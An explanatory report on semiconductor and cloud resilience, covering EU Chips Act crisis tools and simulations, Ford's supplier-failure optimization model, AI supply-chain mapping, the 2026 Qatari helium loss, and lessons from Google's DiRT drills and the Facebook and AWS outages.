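The Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative (CHIPDIPLO) is a consortium of four European research institutes, led by Institut Montaigne in Paris and partly funded by the EU. In November 2025 it held a simulation in Brussels with the European Commission. According to Institut Montaigne's *Rehearsing the EU’s Response to Semiconductor Supply Disruptions* (2025), officials from all 27 member states faced a fictional disruption at major chip manufacturing hubs. They tried out the EU's emergency procedures and examined how a shortage would affect sectors such as energy, health, defense and digital infrastructure.

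Those procedures come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023), known as the Chips Act. The Commission proposed a replacement in June 2026, the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), which keeps the same basic sequence. Under the proposal, a national authority that learns of a serious risk to chip supplies alerts the Commission, which calls a meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, a body of national officials. If a shortage threatens essential products in critical sectors, the Commission can ask the Council, where the member states' governments vote, to activate a "crisis stage" for up to 12 months. The Commission can then use three tools:

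- **Information requests.** Companies in the chip supply chain must report their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions. A company that withholds the information or gives false answers, deliberately or through gross negligence, risks a fine of up to €300,000.
- **Priority-rated orders.** The Commission can make a factory fill an order for a critical sector before its other orders, at a fair price. This applies mainly to factories that have a special status under the law or accepted the obligation in return for public money. The factory is not liable to the customers whose orders it delays as a result. If it refuses, it can face penalties of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day.
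- **Common purchasing.** If at least two member states ask, the Commission can buy chips or other crisis-relevant products on behalf of all the states that want to join.

The Commission may use priority-rated orders only as a last resort. It must first hear from the company, and it cannot issue an order if the factory is technically unable to fill it.

### The trouble with ordering chips in a hurry

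Kleinhans (2022), in *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #3*, reviewed the draft Act's tools and judged none of them generally effective. A chip takes four to six months to make, and an official order cannot shorten that. Moving the work to another fab is no quicker, since redesigning the chip may take more than nine months. Fabs are already nearly full during a shortage, so every priority order delays another customer's. A different company often does the packaging, and the order might not bind that company. If the fab is short of a chemical, giving a customer priority does not help.

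Common purchasing is difficult because buyers struggle to agree on what the Commission should buy. A modern car contains about a thousand chips, many of them specific to one manufacturer or model. Kleinhans thought governments should instead push the industries that use chips to hold larger stocks and find second suppliers before a crisis.

The Commission can't send a priority-rated order to a fab in Taiwan, yet it says the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nm, including AI chips. The Commission hopes for a leading-edge plant in Europe, but pilot production there might begin only between 2030 and 2033.

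There is still a reasonable case for using the tools in a long shortage, such as the one that began in 2020 and had lasted more than two years when Kleinhans wrote. If a fab already makes the right chip, chips ordered in the first month could arrive before the initial crisis stage ends. The order would not increase the total supply, but a hospital supplier might get some chips that would otherwise have gone into games consoles. Whether that is worth the disruption depends on how badly the hospital needs them. A company that took public money on these terms would have little reason to call the order unfair.

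Information requests are easier to defend. The officials in RAND's exercise knew too little about the supply chain to choose a response, and a legal power to request this information from companies would address that problem. But Kleinhans argues that governments also lack the analysts and expertise to interpret the answers. Common purchasing might work better for AI chips than for car chips because many data-center operators buy the same few processors, though Europe would still have to outbid American buyers for them.

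It is also unclear how much of this the officials could have used when they met. In *The European Chips Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Lotito reports that EU auditors found in 2025 that the crisis mechanisms were not yet ready for use. At the time of the audit, six companies were still going through the approvals needed for priority-rated orders.

### Changes in the 2026 proposal

The proposal is mostly meant to give the Commission better information earlier. According to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*, the Commission complained that the existing system relies heavily on voluntary sharing outside a crisis. The official evaluation of the 2023 Act found that monitoring focused on manufacturers and customs data, while information about materials, equipment, design tools and chip users remained fragmented. Under the proposal, the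 Commission could demand information after an alert, before anyone had declared a crisis.

It would also set up a platform where companies share data that is not commercially sensitive. The platform would serve as a "digital twin," a computer model of the chip supply chain that analysts could use for stress tests. As an incentive to join, participating companies would not have to answer individual information requests. But the platform is open only to "domestic undertakings." If that excludes Asian suppliers, the model will be least complete for the parts of the supply chain on which Europe depends most. The Commission could still send requests to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but a fine of €300,000 may be too small to make a large chipmaker disclose its secrets.

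The proposal also moves partway toward Kleinhans's alternative. The Commission could identify sectors at particular risk and recommend measures such as finding second suppliers. If a sector did not do enough, the Commission could make stockpiling and diversification compulsory. Those measures could help with AI chips made abroad, which priority-rated orders cannot cover. The proposal otherwise keeps priority-rated orders and common purchasing, so the objections about production times still apply.

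### Exercises without published findings

CHIPDIPLO held a second exercise on July 8, 2026, this time with about 40 participants from the chip industry and other businesses. In the scenario, critical manufacturing inputs became scarce while tensions between the United States and China grew (CHIPDIPLO, 2026). The choice of inputs is interesting because Kleinhans had made a partial exception for chemicals and wafers, where he thought reserves or common purchasing might help under very specific conditions. He spoke at the consortium's public conference the next day, after experts had discussed the findings in a closed meeting.

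The consortium's two announcements give the organizers, the kind of participants, the broad scenario and the purpose, but no findings. The Commission says it will write a crisis plan by the second quarter of 2027 that builds on the 2025 simulation with member states, but its proposal does not include the simulation's findings. FDD, by contrast, published the teams' moves, their disagreements and the Taiwanese players' ratings of their own weaknesses.

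There are good reasons for some secrecy. Companies have trade secrets, officials speak more freely in private, and a list of Europe's weak points would help anyone planning to exploit them. But one consortium member, the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy in Brussels, did publish a full paper on a separate exercise about Europe's role in a war over Taiwan (CSDS (2025)).

Outsiders cannot tell whether the 27 governments agreed to activate the crisis stage, how long the decision took, or whether anyone found a factory that could fill a priority-rated order. Those answers would be direct evidence on Kleinhans's objection and would help the lawmakers who must decide on the new proposal. An AI company also can't check whether the scenario left out something it depends on, such as high-bandwidth memory. The organizers could probably publish the timeline and the procedural problems without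 naming any company.

### Physical chains and legal powers

Secrecy does more harm to an exercise on legal powers than it would to one like Energy Siege. An outsider can recalculate Energy Siege's results from the capacities of tankers, storage tanks and power stations, and notice that a 5% cut is too small. Nobody can calculate whether a ministry will answer a request in time or whether governments will agree that a shortage counts as a crisis. The officials responsible have to try it, and if they keep the results secret, outsiders have very little evidence.

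FDD's players traced the fuel as far as the fabs but did not work out who would receive the remaining chips. The November simulation dealt with the chip shortage itself, but testing a legal procedure cannot show how many days of gas Taiwan has left in storage. Connecting the two kinds of exercise would help because Taiwan's energy players expected to be preparing to shut export industries by day 7, while a European priority-rated order would take at least four months to produce a chip. In FDD's account, the players representing the EU considered sanctions, port investigations and insurance subsidies, but there is no sign that they considered using the Chips Act.

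## Ford's simulated supplier failures and what the method shows for AI chips

The Taiwan team in FDD's exercise could have used a short calculation to see that its proposed power cut was too small. A large manufacturer would need thousands of such calculations, one for each supplier that might fail. Ford Motor Company automated them in a three-year project with David Simchi-Levi, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues. Their model removes one supplier site at a time, calculates the best way to keep building cars without it, and records what Ford would still lose.

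### Why the model needs no probabilities

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes Ford as a company with more than 50 plants, 130,000 different parts and 1,400 direct suppliers at 4,400 sites. Up to ten tiers of suppliers lie between Ford and its raw materials. In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted a second-tier supplier (a supplier's supplier), and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines.

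A traditional risk analysis estimates how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. Ford's managers thought doing this for every direct supplier site would take two or three years, and the results would be obsolete by then. The probability estimates would also be unreliable, because any one factory burns down too rarely for anyone to measure how often it happens. Companies in this position tend to watch a few suppliers, usually those that make large and expensive components.

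Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate the damage a site's shutdown would cause before considering how likely it is. If a factory sends no parts for eight weeks, Ford loses the same production whether a fire or a flood closed it. The remedies, such as extra stock or a second supplier, are usually the same too. Many sites turn out not to matter, so analysts need to estimate the probability of a shutdown for far fewer of them.

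This only postpones the question of probability, because how much Ford should spend on protecting each important site depends partly on how often the site is likely to fail. The cause of a failure also matters more than the argument implies, because it determines which sites fail together. A fire may close one factory, while an earthquake may close every factory in the region. The model can simulate losing several sites at once, and Ford sometimes treated a whole region as a single site, but someone has to decide which sites to group together.

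### The optimization

The model represents the supply chain as a network in which each node is a part or a manufacturing step at a particular site, and the links are flows of parts. It shuts down one node for its time to recover (how long it needs to return to full operation). An optimizer then finds the way to use up stock, redirect parts and idle plants that minimizes losses. The model repeats this for every node.

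For the final stage of production, the optimizer solves this problem:

minimize Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*l*ⱼ

subject to

Σᵢ *y*ᵢⱼ + *l*ⱼ ≥ *d*ⱼ*t* − *s*ⱼ for every product *j*

Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ ≤ *c*ᵢ*t* for every plant *i* that still works

Here *t* is the failed site's time to recover and *f*ⱼ is the profit on one unit of product *j*. The optimizer chooses *y*ᵢⱼ, the units of product *j* that plant *i* makes during that time, and *l*ⱼ, the sales of product *j* that Ford loses. Neither can be negative. The first constraint requires production and lost sales together to cover demand (*d*ⱼ per week) minus the units in stock (*s*ⱼ). The second keeps each plant within its weekly capacity, *c*ᵢ. The smallest achievable loss is the site's "performance impact."

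A larger version follows parts through several tiers of suppliers and adds the rule that the scarcest input limits production. If each car needs four wheels and only 800 wheels arrive, a plant can build at most 200 cars, however many engines it has.

The same constraints give Ford's time to survive without the failed site, which is the largest possible *t* with no lost sales (every *l*ⱼ is zero). If a site's time to survive is longer than its time to recover, Ford can wait for it to reopen without losing a sale.

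The second measure, time to survive, was necessary because it does not depend on the failed supplier's recovery estimate, and those estimates were unreliable. In The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*, a republished article from 2015, Simchi-Levi explained that suppliers gave optimistic answers because they knew a manufacturer would not accept a long recovery time. At Ford, the time to survive ranged from a few days for some supplier sites to more than 50 weeks for others. A supplier with a long time to survive could be wrong about its recovery by a month with little effect, so Ford could focus on questioning those with short ones.

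The model's optimizer always finds the best response to a supplier failure, but real managers would have to find it during a crisis, perhaps while competitors were calling the same backup supplier. If the data are accurate, the calculated loss is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

The model also ignores the time that parts spend in production. Simchi-Levi and colleagues consider this reasonable when the disruption is much longer than the production process, but a chip takes months to make. In *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), from Purdue's Mitch Daniels School of Management, Simchi-Levi described later work with the car parts supplier Denso on a semiconductor wafer plant. They found that recovering from a 10-day interruption there could take six to twelve months. An analyst who entered ten days as the time to recover might conclude that the plant hardly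 mattered.

### What Ford found

One run of the model covered 4,534 sites that support Ford's North American assembly plants.

| Effect on vehicle production | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,773 | 61% |
| Very low | 805 | 18% |
| Low, medium or high | 548 | 12% |
| Very high | 408 | 9% |

MIT News, covering an earlier analysis, also reported that a short stoppage at 61% of direct suppliers would cause no loss, but it said that a stoppage at about 2% would have a very large effect. The 2% figure may differ from the later analysis's because the two used different thresholds, or because the earlier one measured profit instead of vehicles.

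The amount Ford spent at a supplier's site was almost useless for predicting the damage if the site failed. Simchi-Levi and colleagues call the two uncorrelated, and they found some of the largest exposures among cheap, standardized parts. They support the claim of no correlation with a scatter chart of disguised data but give no correlation coefficient, so outsiders can't tell whether the relationship was weak or absent. They introduce the chart as a closer look at the sites with very high impact. If it shows mainly those sites, the relationship would look weaker than it is across all suppliers.

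Whatever the exact coefficient, Ford found about 1,500 more supplier sites that deserved more of its attention, and over 400 sites in its monitoring program whose failure would make little difference. A two-week stoppage at one of the newly recognized high-impact sites could cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue. One of the hidden risks was a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had mostly ignored because they spent so little on it.

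These numbers are approximate. Simchi-Levi and colleagues write that 2,600 direct supplier sites would affect vehicle production, but by the table above, only 1,761 would. They do not explain the difference. The two figures may come from different runs.

The results also come from a model. Ford's purchasing staff helped check the output, but the paper does not compare a predicted loss with a real one. The closest thing to a test came in February 2020, when Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the same measures to predict that supply disruptions from COVID-19 would force thousands of American and European plants to slow down or close by mid-March. Many did close then, but the virus had already reached those countries and closed plants directly, so the date alone cannot show that the inventory calculation was right.

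### Why a cheap part can stop production

The equations help explain the result about spending because they include the profit on a finished car but not the price of its parts. Ford can't sell a car without a required sensor or without seats, so it loses the same profit if either is missing.

Ford has also had more reason and more power to protect its supply of seats than its supply of sensors. It spends enough with the seat maker to ask for a backup factory in another region, but it has little influence over a company that sells it a few dollars' worth of sensors. Low profit margins tend to drive out competitors, so there may be no second sensor maker. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning products around standard components, which would let Ford buy more from one supplier and then require it to have two sites.

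Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about the inputs to AI. If an input is a small part of a product's cost, a large increase in the input's price hardly changes that cost, but losing the input altogether could stop production. An AI company's largest expenses are therefore a poor guide to which missing inputs could stop its work.

### An invented accelerator maker

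Suppose a company sells 100 AI accelerators (processors specialized for AI) a week and has 300 finished units in stock. Packaging site A makes 60 a week. Site B makes 40 and can increase production to 50. Both sites use an insulating film from the same supplier, and four weeks of film are in stock, enough for 400 accelerators. Assume every failure lasts 20 weeks.

Customers will want 2,000 accelerators during that time. The stock covers 300, so production and lost sales must add up to 1,700. If *y*ᴀ and *y*ʙ are the numbers that the two sites make and *l* is the number of lost sales, the optimizer has to

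minimize *l*, subject to

*y*ᴀ + *y*ʙ + *l* ≥ 1,700

*y*ᴀ ≤ 1,200

*y*ʙ ≤ 1,000

If site A fails, *y*ᴀ is zero and site B can make 1,000 accelerators, so the company loses 700 sales. It is short by 50 accelerators a week, so its stock lasts 6 weeks. If B fails instead, A still makes 60 a week, the stock lasts 7.5 weeks, and the company loses 500 sales.

If the film supplier fails, both sites work normally for four weeks and then stop. The finished stock lasts another three weeks. That makes 7 weeks of supply, followed by 13 weeks in which the company has nothing to sell, so it loses 1,300 sales. In the optimization, this failure adds one line:

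*y*ᴀ + *y*ʙ ≤ 400

| What fails for 20 weeks | Supply lasts | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging site A | 6 weeks | 700 |
| Packaging site B | 7.5 weeks | 500 |
| The film supplier | 7 weeks | 1,300 |

An analyst who does not know about the shared supplier will leave out that line. The program will then remove A and B in turn and report the loss of A as the worst case, with 700 lost sales and no sign that a larger loss is possible.

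The analyst could have the program remove both packaging sites at once. It would report a larger loss of 1,700, because the sites could not use up the stored film. But if the sites are in different countries, the analyst might reasonably dismiss this as two unlikely accidents in the same month. A network the size of Ford's also has more than ten million possible pairs of sites. The map shows that these two sites depend on the same film supplier, so one failure could stop both.

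The map also changes what the company should buy. A third packaging site that could package 50 a week would eliminate the loss from a failure at A, but the company would still lose 1,300 sales in a film failure if the new site used the same film. Stocking another 13 weeks of film would prevent that loss, if the film keeps that long, and would probably cost much less than a packaging site.

The example also shows why the company needs both of Simchi-Levi's measures. Site A is the worse failure only if the outage lasts less than eight weeks, but a ranking by time to survive would put it first because supply lasts a week longer without the film than without A. At eight weeks the company has lost 100 sales in either case, and after that it loses 100 more each week without the film but only 50 without A. If the film supplier promised to recover within seven weeks, the model would show no loss,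 even though a 20-week outage would be the worst of the three.

Even this ranking doesn't settle which protection to pay for first. Site A would cause the larger expected loss if a 20-week failure were more than about 1.9 times as likely there as at the film supplier. The company does need to consider probabilities here, but only to make a rough comparison between the two suppliers.

### The missing second tier

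The film supplier in the example is a supplier's supplier, like the company in the Thai floods, and Ford knew least about companies at that level. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that car parts makers had long been reluctant to tell manufacturers who their own suppliers were. Ford therefore began with its direct suppliers and put off collecting detailed data on lower tiers until it knew which parts mattered most.

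This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works less well for shared suppliers. The model can simulate the failure of a second-tier supplier by disrupting all the direct suppliers that depend on it, if Ford knows which ones they are. The first pass could miss a cause that links several sites that each seem harmless. In the accelerator example, neither packaging site looks as important as the film that both use.

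A real case followed the same pattern in 2012, when production stopped at a European plant whose polymer most parts makers used in fuel tanks, brake components and seat fabrics, according to MIT News. A carmaker might have bought those parts from three companies without knowing that all three relied on the same plant. The plant took six months to restart.

*Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) points out that an ordinary stress test depends on which starting events the analyst chooses. A reverse test starts with an unacceptable outcome, such as 1,000 lost sales, and searches for the failures that could cause it. This would help an analyst who had never thought of removing the film supplier, but only if the supplier was already in the model.

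### Maps of the AI supply chain

Many inputs to chips could play the same role as the film. Chipmaking can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals, according to an OECD figure in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Researchers have recently tried several ways of mapping the industry from public information.

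In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 developers of large AI models and searched the web for news of their partnerships, investments and other deals. They used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, producing a network of about 9,700 organizations. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were entirely correct, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked because the sources were unavailable.

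The map is most complete near the model developers. It misses private deals and most sources in languages other than English. For example, a Japanese company that sells film to a chip packaging plant in Taiwan is unlikely to appear in English-language news about OpenAI. The dataset also has no fields for production capacity, inventories or recovery times, so running Ford's calculation on it would require collecting those separately.

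Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints partly by counting each company's links to companies outside its own cluster. Among companies connected to AI computing and hardware, Nvidia came first with 165. TSMC was eighth with 27, one fewer than OpenAI, although it makes the processors that most of the others depend on. TSMC did come first when companies were ranked by how far up the supply chain they are. Counting links may mislead AI companies much as spending misled Ford, because an important supplier can have few links, like the film supplier in the accelerator example, which has only two customers.

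Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, went further up the chain by starting with over 21,000 chip companies. They searched archived versions of the companies' websites for suppliers, partners and owners, which produced a network of more than 1,300 companies. When tested on pages that people had labeled, the method found about 70% of the pages that described a business relationship, and 88% of the pages it picked out did describe one.

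Köse and colleagues compared their results with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the 493 companies found in both sources, the database had 3,031 supplier links and the websites yielded 1,692, but only 380 links were the same. They note that this is far more overlap than chance would produce and that their method adds many links the database lacks. However, each source lacked most of the links found in the other, which suggests that neither provides a complete map.

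If the two sources had collected links independently, their overlap of 380 would imply a total of about 13,500 links (3,031 × 1,692 ÷ 380). Together they list 4,343, or about a third. This estimate is rough because both sources probably over-represent well-known relationships, which would make the true total higher, while false or outdated links would make it lower. Even a complete list of links between these companies would omit companies that appear in neither source.

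Akimitsu used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure concentration in whole layers of the industry instead of links between companies. The index adds up the squares of companies' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Layer | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 |
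| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 |
| Gallium production (by country) | Close to 9,800 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |

A table like this can point to inputs that might have only one source. It does not show which packaging plants buy from that source or how much of the input they have in stock. An AI company could use it to decide what to ask its suppliers, starting with whether its two packaging sites buy any material from the same factory. The platform in the European Commission's chip proposal might collect some of these answers, but only from companies that join.

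### The loss of Qatari helium in 2026

Chip factories need very pure helium, and in March 2026 they lost one of their main sources. S&P Global (2026) reported that Iranian missiles had extensively damaged Ras Laffan Industrial City in Qatar, the site of one of only two plants in the world that make semiconductor-grade helium. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium.

In April, Brandon Daniels, head of the supply chain risk company Exiger, expected higher prices and some rationing over the next three to six months. He thought chipmakers would suffer less than other users because they could afford to pay more. Analysts at S&P Global Energy warned that a long interruption would still eventually affect chips. They expected memory prices to rise and producers to prioritize their most profitable chips, putting products outside data centers at greater risk. They did not report that any chip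 factory had stopped.

The reasoning resembles Akimitsu's. A chipmaker can pay several times the normal price for helium because helium is a small part of a chip's cost, but paying more helps only while someone still has helium to sell.

Qatar's share of world helium production is a poor guide to how long a particular factory could run without Qatari helium. Suppose two factories each store four weeks' worth of helium and cannot replace what they buy from Qatar. If Qatar stops supplying them, a factory that bought 30% of its helium there will use up its stock in about 13 weeks (4 ÷ 0.3), while one that bought all of it there will run out in four. An AI company would need its chipmaker's purchasing records, and perhaps the gas distributor's, to know how exposed its chipmaker is.

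Qatar also liquefies natural gas for export at Ras Laffan, and helium is a by-product of that gas. Taiwan's power stations burn some of the gas, so damage to Ras Laffan could reduce a Taiwanese chip factory's supplies of both helium and electricity. A map that listed the gas company and the helium distributor as separate suppliers would not show this shared dependency unless it also recorded where each gets its product.

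## Deliberate outages at Google and Meta, and real cloud failures

Ford's method can only remove suppliers that someone has already mapped. Fault injection avoids that limit, at least inside a company's own data centers. Google and Meta have used it for years, and some of their engineers have written about what they found. Real cloud failures, a few of which have detailed public reports, give some idea of what these drills miss.

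### Google's staged earthquake

Google's site reliability engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing program (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, a chapter in a book on chaos engineering. Krishnan, in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), describes it as an annual event that lasts several days and involves hundreds of people. The organizers break live systems. They also bar key experts and managers from taking part, to see whether everyone else can manage without them.

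The program started small, with teams writing tests of their own services. The organizers insisted that these tests cause no disruption, which made some of them not very useful. The first major outage the organizers caused took down the servers that manage Google's source code and exposed several critical functions that had no second copy. After fixing those, they simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

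To simulate the earthquake, the organizers took down a data center in the area that housed many internal systems. Some services turned out to run nowhere else. Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their own workstations, but the organizers had disconnected the Mountain View campus too, so those backups also failed. The login systems then began to fail in ways few people had expected, locking most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, everyone went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafés.

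Other problems were organizational. Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty, but redirecting the alerts to them required a system that the outage had disabled. The approval-tracking software moved successfully to another site but was no use there, because all the approvers were in Mountain View and only they could change the list of approvers. In a separate test of a long power cut, data center staff had to buy diesel without their usual approvers. They did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they found an employee willing to charge a six-figure sum to his own credit card.

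In the first drill of the emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and the organizers learned that the line could hold only 40. A tabletop exercise could probably have revealed the problem with the approvers, since they presumably knew where they worked. The limit on callers would have been harder to find through discussion, because the plan looked fine until people used it.

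### How a chaos experiment works

DiRT is a large scheduled event. Chaos engineering is the broader practice of deliberately causing failures as experiments, many of them small and frequent. The earlier example of two data centers, with an undocumented login service at the first, can illustrate the steps of such an experiment.

The engineers start with a hypothesis that the test could disprove, for example that 99% of jobs at the second site will start within a minute even if they cannot reach the first. They limit the test to perhaps 200 randomly chosen jobs, so that few customers suffer if the hypothesis is wrong. The fault could be a rule that blocks those jobs from contacting the first site for ten minutes. The engineers compare the blocked jobs with similar jobs that they left alone, because some jobs fail on any day. They also agree beforehand on when to abort, and might remove the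 block at once if more than ten of the selected jobs fail or if failures elsewhere rise above their usual rate.

The login service would make every blocked job fail, but a dependency that affects only a few jobs is harder to find. If a fault makes a fraction *q* of jobs fail and the test covers *n* jobs, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in a thousand, a test of 200 jobs has an 18% chance of producing a failure, and a test of about 3,000 jobs has a 95% chance. Limiting the scope therefore protects customers partly by making the test less likely to produce one.

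Google's safeguards are similar. Krishnan writes that engineers from several fields review every test, and that each test needs a plan to reverse it. Engineers can first try a new test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, though the copy may be set up differently from the real one. If a team knows its service would fail, the organizers count it as failed without breaking it. Teams that are confident of passing must still take the test. During the event, staff in a command center watch all the tests and reverse any that go wrong.

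Krishnan also wants teams to test simple failures year-round instead of saving them for DiRT. For example, they could test whether the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical network addresses, can switch to a backup. If it can't, that failure alone may keep a whole data center from recovering.

### Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook, as Meta was then called, had long run "storm" drills, in which engineers took a service, a data center or an entire region offline. None of the drills had simulated the loss of the backbone, the fiber network that links all its data centers. In October 2021 the company lost the backbone in an outage that lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

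Facebook (2021) published an engineering account of its outage the next day. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected every data center. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company gave no further details.

The second failure came from a safety rule. Facebook's smaller sites contain DNS servers, which announce to the rest of the internet how to reach them. Engineers had programmed each site to withdraw its announcement if it could not contact the data centers, because this usually means that the site has a bad connection. When the backbone failed, every site lost contact and withdrew its announcement, so the rest of the internet could not find the DNS servers even though they were still running.

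The rule would probably have seemed to work well in a drill that disconnected one of these sites, because users could still have reached the others. It caused trouble only when all the sites lost contact for the same reason, so repeating the drill at each site in turn would not have revealed the problem.

Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centers remotely because the normal network was down and so was the out-of-band network, a separate route meant for emergencies. The company did not explain why the out-of-band network failed. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools for investigating outages. Engineers had to go to the data centers in person, where security measures slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to modify.

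Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reported that employees could not enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Facebook's account does not mention badges. It attributes the delay at the data centers to security that worked as intended, and argues that better everyday protection is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right, but the company could have judged the tradeoff better if it had timed the security procedure in a drill.

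The storm drills did help when services were restored. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have endangered electrical equipment or caused new crashes from the surge in traffic. Because engineers had practiced bringing back whole regions, they knew how to increase the load gradually, and they avoided another systemwide failure. Nobody had rehearsed this outage, but the drills still applied because many different outages end with the same kind of restart.

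### The AWS failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its cloud data centers into regions, each containing several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers intended to fail independently of the other zones. In the Northern Virginia region, many other AWS services rely on a database called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces how a missing address for that database led to an outage of more than 14 hours.

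One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of DynamoDB's network addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. AWS runs the copies in three different zones so that the system keeps working if one fails.

Shortly before midnight on October 19, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusually long delays. The Planner wrote many more plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor applied one of the newest. As the second Enactor began deleting old plans, the first overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its earlier check was out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed all the addresses for DynamoDB in the region. None of the three Enactors could repair the record, so people had to fix it.

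AWS describes the three Enactors as fully independent, but they all wrote to the same record. Having three could protect the system against a power cut in one zone, but a badly timed interaction between any two could still break it.

The failure then spread:

| Began (Pacific time) | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., October 19 | DynamoDB | Its address record was empty |
| 11:48 p.m. | Checks on the physical servers behind EC2, which rents out virtual servers | The checks need DynamoDB |
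| 2:25 a.m., October 20 | Launches of new virtual servers, after DynamoDB had recovered | The program that manages the physical servers could not catch up |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some load balancers, which spread traffic among servers | New servers went into use before their network settings arrived, so health checks failed |
| 7:04 a.m. | Parts of Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, and Amazon Connect, which runs call centers | Failed health checks shut down machines, and EC2 had trouble replacing them |

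The problem in the third row did the most damage. The management program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and can't place new work on a server without one. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to restrict incoming work and restart some of the machines that run the program. By 5:28 a.m., the program had re-established its leases.

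Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in about two and a half hours, so roughly four-fifths of the outage came after they repaired the original fault. Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout. An AI company with a job in progress there could have kept its machines but might have been unable to replace one that broke.

Some of the affected services had no obvious connection to a database in Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries with one common type of login in any region, because Redshift looked up user groups through Northern Virginia. Customers also could not open support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account information began returning incorrect data. AWS had designed the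 site to ignore that system if it did not respond, but had not planned for incorrect responses.

A drill would probably not have revealed the first fault, because even in a test environment, engineers would have had to delay one Enactor by the right amount while another was cleaning up. Redshift's dependency would have been much easier to find. Engineers could have blocked a few test clusters in Europe from contacting Northern Virginia and watched the queries fail. They could have tested the support site with wrong answers as well as missing ones.

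A drill could have saved the most time by exposing the lease problem. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure that also spread to other services, so the company knew that those services depended on DynamoDB. It apparently did not know that EC2 could not recover by itself after a long interruption. A drill that cut off DynamoDB for ten minutes might not have shown this, because the leases expired gradually over more than two hours.

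A test on too few servers might also have missed this problem. Suppose a management program can renew 1,000 leases a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. In a test with 4,000 servers, the program would finish in four minutes and pass. With 20,000 servers, most attempts would expire while waiting, and the retries would join the same queue. AWS plans to add tests of this recovery process to its existing large-scale tests.

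### When the repair tool needs the broken service

Facebook's network failure took down DNS, which engineers needed to use their network repair tools. In a circular dependency like this, the tool for repairing service A needs B, which needs A. The circle may have several more steps, each owned by a different team. Nobody notices it while A is running, because the repair tool works.

During an earlier failure of AWS's storage service, S3, staff could not update the public page that shows which services are working, because the software for editing the page relied on S3. They posted on Twitter instead, and AWS later changed the software to run across several regions. In the 2025 failure, engineers had to restore some internal tools' access to DynamoDB before they could continue the recovery. Google had a similar dependency among its staff, since only the missing approvers could appoint their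 own replacements.

A repair tool that depends on the service it repairs needs some way to work without that service, such as a list of addresses stored on a laptop or a login that does not go through the company's network. A second copy of the tool does not help if it needs the same service. A tool with few dependencies can still fail. AWS had deliberately given the Enactor few dependencies so that it could help in any recovery, but it could not handle the damaged record it found.

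Engineers can search for circular dependencies without causing an outage by cutting off only the repair tools. For example, Facebook could have blocked a few engineers' laptops from the backbone and the company's DNS, then asked those engineers to reach a router through the emergency network. This would imitate a worldwide failure for the people who must fix it. The test would miss a dependency deeper in the emergency network, such as equipment that itself needed the backbone, unless the engineers cut off that equipment too. It is still probably one of the best tests available for the risk it involves.

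Removing the circular dependency can also weaken security. An emergency login that skips the usual checks also helps attackers, so the company has to guard it closely. But storing the only password in a safe inside the building that nobody can enter creates another circular dependency.

### Strikes on data centers in 2026

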